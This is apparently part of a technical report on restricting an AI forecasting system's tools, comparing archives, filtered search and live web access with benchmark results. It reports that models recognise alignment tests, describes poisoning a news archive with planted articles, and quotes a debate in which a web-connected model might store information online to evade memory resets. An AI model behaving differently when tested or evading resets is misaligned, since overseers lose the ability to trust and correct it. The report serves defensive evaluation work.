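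Newer models are more likely to consider that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The 96% rate doesn't show that the model can recognize a test, because the model might consider the possibility just as often in real conversations.

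Hsu and Arnesen's six models, however, mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, a gap of at least 33.5 percentage points for every model. Somebody who guessed "test" whenever a model mentioned one would be right at least two-thirds of the time, so the bound allows a large difference in behaviour. Models may also recognize tests without saying so. According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe.

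An operator can estimate how recognizable the tests are by training a separate program to distinguish logged test inputs from real ones. If the program succeeds, it may also help the operator find what distinguishes them, such as a test archive that always stops on a Sunday. If it fails, a stronger model may still detect a difference.

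## Measuring the loss in predictive accuracy

Nearly every restriction described so far takes some evidence away from the predictor. A frozen archive lacks this morning's news, a filter may delete a useful article, and a predictor without a search tool would miss Tarn's loan talks. To measure the resulting loss in accuracy, an operator can run the same predictor on the same questions with different tools.

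### Five versions of one predictor

| Setting | What the predictor can use | What the step from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The question and what the model learned in training | – |
| Frozen archive | A local copy of documents that ends on a fixed date | The value of having documents at all |
| Daily archive | The same copy, with new documents added every day | The value of fresh news |
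| Filtered live search | Web results that have passed a filter | The value of sources the archive lacks |
| Open search | The whole web | The value of what the filter removes |

The test has five steps:

1. Write several hundred questions about events that haven't happened yet, as similar as possible to those the predictor will face in use.
2. Fix the model, the prompt and the maximum number of tool calls.
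3. Have the predictor answer every question in every setting on the same day, and keep the answers sealed.
4. Score the answers after the events have happened.
5. Compare the settings question by question.

Live search sends queries to outsiders even in a test, so the operator should leave out any question whose answer a burst of searches could affect. The operator would exclude a question about Tarn's payment but could keep one about a large company's next earnings report.

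The Brier score is the main measure. When an honest, well-calibrated predictor lacks a piece of evidence, its expected score worsens by the information gap, which is the average squared difference between its forecasts with and without that evidence. If lacking the loan article moves the forecast on Tarn from 0.2 to 0.4, the loss is (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04. An average loss of 0.01 means the two forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points.

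Calibration needs a separate check, because an investor who weighs a probability against a cost needs the probability to be right. To calculate the expected calibration error, the operator sorts the forecasts into ten bins by probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. If a bin's 50 forecasts average 0.2 and 15 of the 50 events happen, the gap is 0.1. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

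Comparing question by question matters because some questions are hard in every setting. Suppose the scores in each setting have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the scores in two settings have a correlation of 0.92. The difference between the two scores on one question then has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.25² × (1 − 0.92)) = 0.1

With 250 questions, the 95% interval for the average difference is ±1.96 × 0.1/√250, or about ±0.012. If the operator had used different questions in each setting, the interval would be ±0.044. Differences between good search tools are often smaller than 0.012. Narrowing the paired interval to ±0.005 would take about 1,540 questions.

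### How later information leaks into tests on past questions

Waiting for events can take months, so many researchers test on questions that have already resolved and try to hide everything published since. This is fairly easy with a frozen archive but much harder with a live search engine, which returns updated pages and uses current rankings.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Brave's search service. An agent forecasting as if on 30 January 2026 searched for information on the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics, using a filter that should have excluded anything later. One result was dated 9 January but named all three medallists of the race on 8 February.

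In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how common this is. Every two days from 14 September 2026, they queried four commercial search services about 150 open prediction-market questions and stored the results. Once the events were over, they reran some of the queries for 60 of the questions, using the services' own date filters. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the original results and from the reruns.

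| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but gave away | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the event | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, rerun with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, rerun with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, rerun with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

Most of the 10% in the first row consists of facts that were already public or false alarms by the model that judged the results. Exa's filter removed pages with later dates but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. The market's own prices scored 0.176 on the larger set of questions, so a forecaster that scored 0.080 would appear far more accurate than the market.

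A small leak is more dangerous than a large one, because a large leak produces a score too good to believe, such as 0.080. If a leak lets the predictor answer a share λ of the questions perfectly, its score falls from B to (1 − λ)B. With B = 0.224, a leak on just 5% of the questions improves the score by 0.011. An operator who compared that search tool with a clean archive would wrongly conclude that the archive made the predictor less accurate.

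Recording search results while the questions are still open avoids this. Anyone can later give the recorded results to a newer model without sending any queries to outsiders. But the newer model can't run new searches based on what it reads, because the recording contains only the results of queries sent at the time.

### What an archive adds to a model without tools

The test in *Forecast-Dojo* comes close to the restricted predictor that an operator might build. Its agents can search and read 18.8 million dated news articles and run Python in a sandbox, but they have no live web access. Twelve models each made forecasts about 230 events with and without these tools, and all twelve did better with them. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.698 to 0.564, and the smallest improvement, by GPT-5.6 Sol, was from 0.650 to 0.554. (These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they run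 from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the other Brier scores here.)

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 216 resolved prediction markets, with and without access to an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. Access improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B improved the most in relative terms, from 0.234 to 0.179. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, got worse, from 0.256 to 0.318. Ye and colleagues think its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

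The archive improved accuracy most on questions about sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in factual detail. It reduced accuracy most on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without tools usually predicted that the song wouldn't. Models with the archive found excited posts by fans and treated them as evidence that the song would succeed.

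Both tests probably overstate what an archive adds to an average forecast. Ye and colleagues kept only markets where Reddit posts from before the close strongly supported the winning side. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) object in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that this favours questions the archive already answers. Forecast-Dojo's developers also dropped questions that their archive covered poorly. An operator's own test should include poorly covered questions, because investors will ask them.

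Wang and colleagues chose their questions without looking at what the archive covered. They asked eight recent models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and gave them an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all from before that date. They report scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100.

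| Model | No tools | Archive | Filtered web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

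The archive improved all eight models' scores, by an average of 2.7 points. For GPT-6 Astra, the change is equivalent to a drop in the ordinary Brier score from 0.209 to 0.180.

The results were less encouraging on an earlier set of 232 questions, as of 1 March 2026, where the archive lowered the scores of two of the three models tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, fell from 54.1 to 52.6. The limit of 20 tool calls per question, compared with 100 in the main test, may explain some of the difference. With only three models and one set of questions, this is not much evidence either way.

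*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest case of retrieval making predictions less accurate. Lu and Zhang tested two small open models on 500 resolved questions. Retrieval from an archive of 17.4 million news articles worsened the Brier score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.159 to 0.250, and that of Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B from 0.192 to 0.226.

The articles contained useful information, since both models became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. But the average forecast rose from 0.20 with no articles to 0.46 with three to five, while only 15% of the events happened. Telling Qwen to pay attention to base rates and using only the most relevant articles lowered its score from 0.250 to 0.184, which is still worse than its score without retrieval. Answering 0.15 to every question would have scored 0.127, better than every version.

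Both of these models are old and small, but the pattern also appears weakly in newer ones. Of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, the weakest, Qwen3.6-35B, gained almost nothing from the archive. Giving it both the archive and the web raised its calibration error from 0.125 to 0.139, while the same tools improved the calibration of the other seven models. It is therefore worth running the setting without tools first, because removing the search tool from a model that can't use evidence doesn't reduce its accuracy.

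### What live search adds to a fresh archive

When Wang and colleagues tested live search on past questions, they screened pages with a separate language model as well as a date filter. The model read each page without seeing the question or the answer, and withheld the page if it contained later information or if the timing was unclear. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages.

All eight models did better with this filtered web search than with the archive. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, the average gain was 0.92 points, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 1.77. Only GPT-6 Sol had an individual gain, 1.50 points, whose interval excluded zero. Wang and colleagues calculate that eight coin flips would all land the same way only 0.8% of the time, but the models answered the same questions from overlapping sources, so their results aren't eight independent tests. Giving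 a model both sources produced no clear gain over either alone.

The average lead is equivalent to about 0.008 on the ordinary Brier scale. By the formula for small leaks, revealing the outcomes of about 4% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole lead. Wang and colleagues rechecked 3,087 pages for 100 questions with a more careful version of the filter and found that the original had passed 14 pages containing later information. Those pages could have affected up to 14 questions. Most later news doesn't reveal an outcome, but leakage could still account for much of the lead.

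The test may also understate how well live search performs. In real use, no filter has to withhold pages whose dates are unclear. The test also used Serper, which returns Google's results and was the weakest of the four services that Tao and colleagues compared. On their questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.255 with Serper and 0.212 to 0.218 with the other three, where lower is better. That difference is larger than the one between the best and worst of four models using the same service, so an operator should compare several search services before estimating how much accuracy is lost by using an archive. The test by Wang and colleagues let models open whole pages, which may have made the choice of service less important.

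The average also hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Average gain from the archive | Average gain from filtered web |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Economy | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Technology | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Health | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Culture | 1.7 | 6.0 |

Only the health difference has an interval that excludes zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that newspapers cover scheduled earnings reports and economic statistics well, while the decisive facts about a drug approval or a product launch are often on the regulator's or company's website. An operator could add copies of those sites to the archive.

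Tarn's payment is a finance question, but the reassuring results for finance questions may not apply to it. Many of those questions were about very large American companies, whereas a small shipping company's loan talks might appear only in the trade press. The archive for Tarn therefore needs the shipping papers as well as the national ones.

### Stale archives and limits on searching

The archive in that test ran up to the forecast date, so the results don't show what happens when an archive is old. Goel and colleagues tested the effect of an aging archive with GPT 5.5 on 330 events from January to March 2026. The model began with 7.1 million articles and could update its forecasts as the simulated weeks passed. In one version, about 244,000 new articles arrived over the period, and in the other, the archive did not change.

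The questions were open-ended, such as who would be Nepal's next prime minister. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer the model rated most likely was right. Accuracy was 24.8% with daily news and 17.9% with the old archive. Only about 3% of the full archive was new, but without that 3% the model answered over a quarter fewer questions correctly.

A weekly copy should lose much less accuracy. On average, the events happened about seven weeks after the archive's last day. If the loss of 6.9 points had built up steadily over that time, a copy three or four days old would lose about half a point. The real loss is probably larger, because the news just before an event tends to be the most informative.

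The loss also varies from week to week, depending on how much new evidence appears. In Forecast-Dojo, agents without memory improved their scores by 0.007 between dates with little new evidence and by 0.071 between dates with the most. Ye and colleagues found that recent posts made little difference to the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-8B. It was right 61.0% of the time when the archive stopped a quarter of the way through a market's life, and 63.4% when the archive ran to the end. A stronger model would probably have made more use of the later posts.

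Limiting searches can reduce accuracy more than using an old archive does. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues asked GPT 5.5 for each forecast one day before the outcome. It was right 31.2% of the time when it chose its own searches, and about half as often when it received only the articles found by a single search for the question's title. That single search is the crudest fixed rule, and better rules would reduce accuracy less. All the searches ran on the local archive, where an operator can allow many follow-up queries.

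The right limit on live searches depends on the model. The capability set for Tarn allowed ten searches and 20 pages. With both sources available, GPT-6 Astra averaged six searches and four pages per question, so it would rarely have reached those limits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 24 searches and nine pages, and scored slightly lower. Across the eight models, those that read more pages tended to gain more from retrieval, so a strict limit might hurt DeepSeek considerably.

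Another restriction is to discard the predictor's context after every run. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly and to make research more expensive. Forecast-Dojo tested the alternative by letting agents carry a notebook from one forecast date to the next. The notebook improved the scores of six models and worsened those of the other six, but it reduced the cost of research by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models. In the test by Tao and colleagues, removing all memory worsened Gemini's average Brier score from 0.228 to 0.237.

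### Planted articles

A local archive keeps the predictor's queries private but can still contain false articles. Someone who wants to influence a forecast can publish a few and wait for a crawler to collect them. Lu and Zhang tested this by having a language model write news articles supporting a chosen answer and adding them to their archive. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the predictor's queries or model.

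One false article pushed the forecast from below 0.5 to above it in 56% of cases, and five did so in 74%. Five neutral articles on the same subject did so in 30%, so some of the effect comes simply from adding more text. Five false articles raised the forecast from 0.15 to 0.95 on whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025.

Naming a famous news agency or an obscure blog as the publisher made no difference. Under the Scientist AI rule, the scaffold should record each document as a claim by its source. This record helps only if the predictor takes the source into account, which these two models did not appear to do. Larger models may do so more reliably.

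Lu and Zhang also tried some defences:

- Accepting only the 2,000 most common publishers removed the effect, until they relabelled the false articles with names from that list. An operator should therefore check the web address from which the crawler fetched an article, and not the publisher's name on the page.
- Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median reduced the shift caused by one false article from 0.13 to 0.03. It also improved the ordinary Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. But five false articles could outvote the real ones, and still shifted forecasts by 0.13.

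For Tarn, the likely attacker would be someone who has bet against its bonds. Three articles about collapsed loan talks might raise the forecast enough for the investor to sell. The restrictions on tool calls don't prevent this, because outsiders would be influencing the investor through the predictor.

Honest but unreliable reports can have a similar effect, and live search finds more of them. One question from Wang and colleagues was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its crew capsule by 15 September, which it didn't. With the archive, no model gave the launch a probability above 0.40. With web search, four models gave it between 0.50 and 0.75. Two of those four cited a launch window that had circulated on social media, although the head of the programme had more recently said the end of the year or later.

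### Evidence that the tests leave out

None of these six studies isolates the value of running code. Forecast-Dojo's agents had search, reading and Python together, FutureSim's agents could run code in every version, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested could only search and read. An operator can measure this value by running the archive setting twice, with and without the Python sandbox. The sandbox should help most on questions like Tarn's, where the answer depends on a calculation. Type-checked programs, which lower scores only slightly on general benchmarks, need the same comparison.

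Some sources are interactive and don't appear as ordinary web text. Tao and colleagues examined cases in which models did much worse than the market, and traced some of them to missing data from sales trackers, streaming counts and dashboards. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market probability of more than 50,000 was 0.99. The album sold 61,000. A read-only data feed might have supplied the missing data.

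Most of these tests also hide market prices so that a model can't simply copy them, but a predictor in real use can consult them. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini the current prices, its Brier score improved by 0.018, about twice the average advantage of filtered web search over an archive. An operator can get bond prices by regular bulk download. However, a forecast that relies on the price is less useful to the investor for deciding whether the price is wrong.

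Private data are harder to study because researchers can't publish them. The bank's loan offer could matter more to the Tarn forecast than all the public articles combined. To estimate how much such documents improve accuracy, the investor would have to run forecasts on records of its own past loans and bonds, with and without the confidential files.

The tests, which cover elections, earnings and football matches, also don't measure how much accuracy a predictor loses when it can't run experiments or ask people questions. A prediction about a new alloy, for example, might depend almost entirely on a laboratory measurement that nobody has made, and a predictor limited to reading could be far less accurate than one that could request the measurement.

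Goel and colleagues deliberately exclude from their simulation cases in which the agent's actions could significantly change events. This is useful because any accuracy gap then comes from information rather than influence over events, as in any test on resolved questions. The restrictions are meant to remove accuracy gained through influence, so an operator shouldn't count that loss as a drawback.

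### The dispute over restricting web access

In 2022, AI safety researchers argued on an online forum about whether OpenAI should have connected WebGPT to the web. Both sides agreed that WebGPT was too weak to be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether the benefits of keeping later models offline would outweigh the drawbacks.

Defenders of web access argued that removing it adds very little safety and makes a model much less useful, so developers would do better to use a slightly less capable model with more access. They thought an AI clever enough to do serious harm online could probably do it some other way, and that the greatest danger comes from making models more intelligent. They also pointed out that WebGPT's training based rewards on people's ratings of its answers and browsing, not on its long-term effects on the web.

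The critics replied that web access is among the most obvious ways for an AI to do harm. They were especially worried about training, because reinforcement learning on the live web rewards a model for acting where its actions have permanent effects and people can't easily supervise it. A model with web access could also store information online to get around any attempt to reset its memory. The critics accepted that restrictions have drawbacks, but thought developers should impose them anyway.

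For forecasting, the results from Wang and colleagues support the defenders of restricted tools if the alternative is no tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.0, the best result without tools, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker model, scored 54.9 with an archive. Removing access to documents reduces accuracy about as much as switching to a far smaller model.

But Qwen got that result from an archive, without live access. Moving from an archive to the web adds much less. GPT-6 Astra with the archive and GPT-6 Sol with the web both scored 57.6, so web access made up for roughly the difference between two models that OpenAI released in the same month. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a better example for the defenders. Without tools it scored below Astra, but with the web it beat Astra with the archive by 0.9 points.

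Because the gap is small, the critics' position sacrifices less accuracy than either side assumed, at least for a system that only has to predict. The defenders were thinking of models that do useful work in the world, and an assistant that books flights can't use last week's copy of an airline's website. Sol with the web predicts about as well as Astra with an archive, but the figures don't measure which of the two is more likely to cause harm.

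The critics worry most about training, for which Forecast-Dojo offers an alternative to the live web. It recorded a larger model researching past events in the archive and trained Qwen3-30B to imitate it, without sending queries to anyone outside. On later events, the smaller model's score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 on the scale from 0 to 2, and it made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4.
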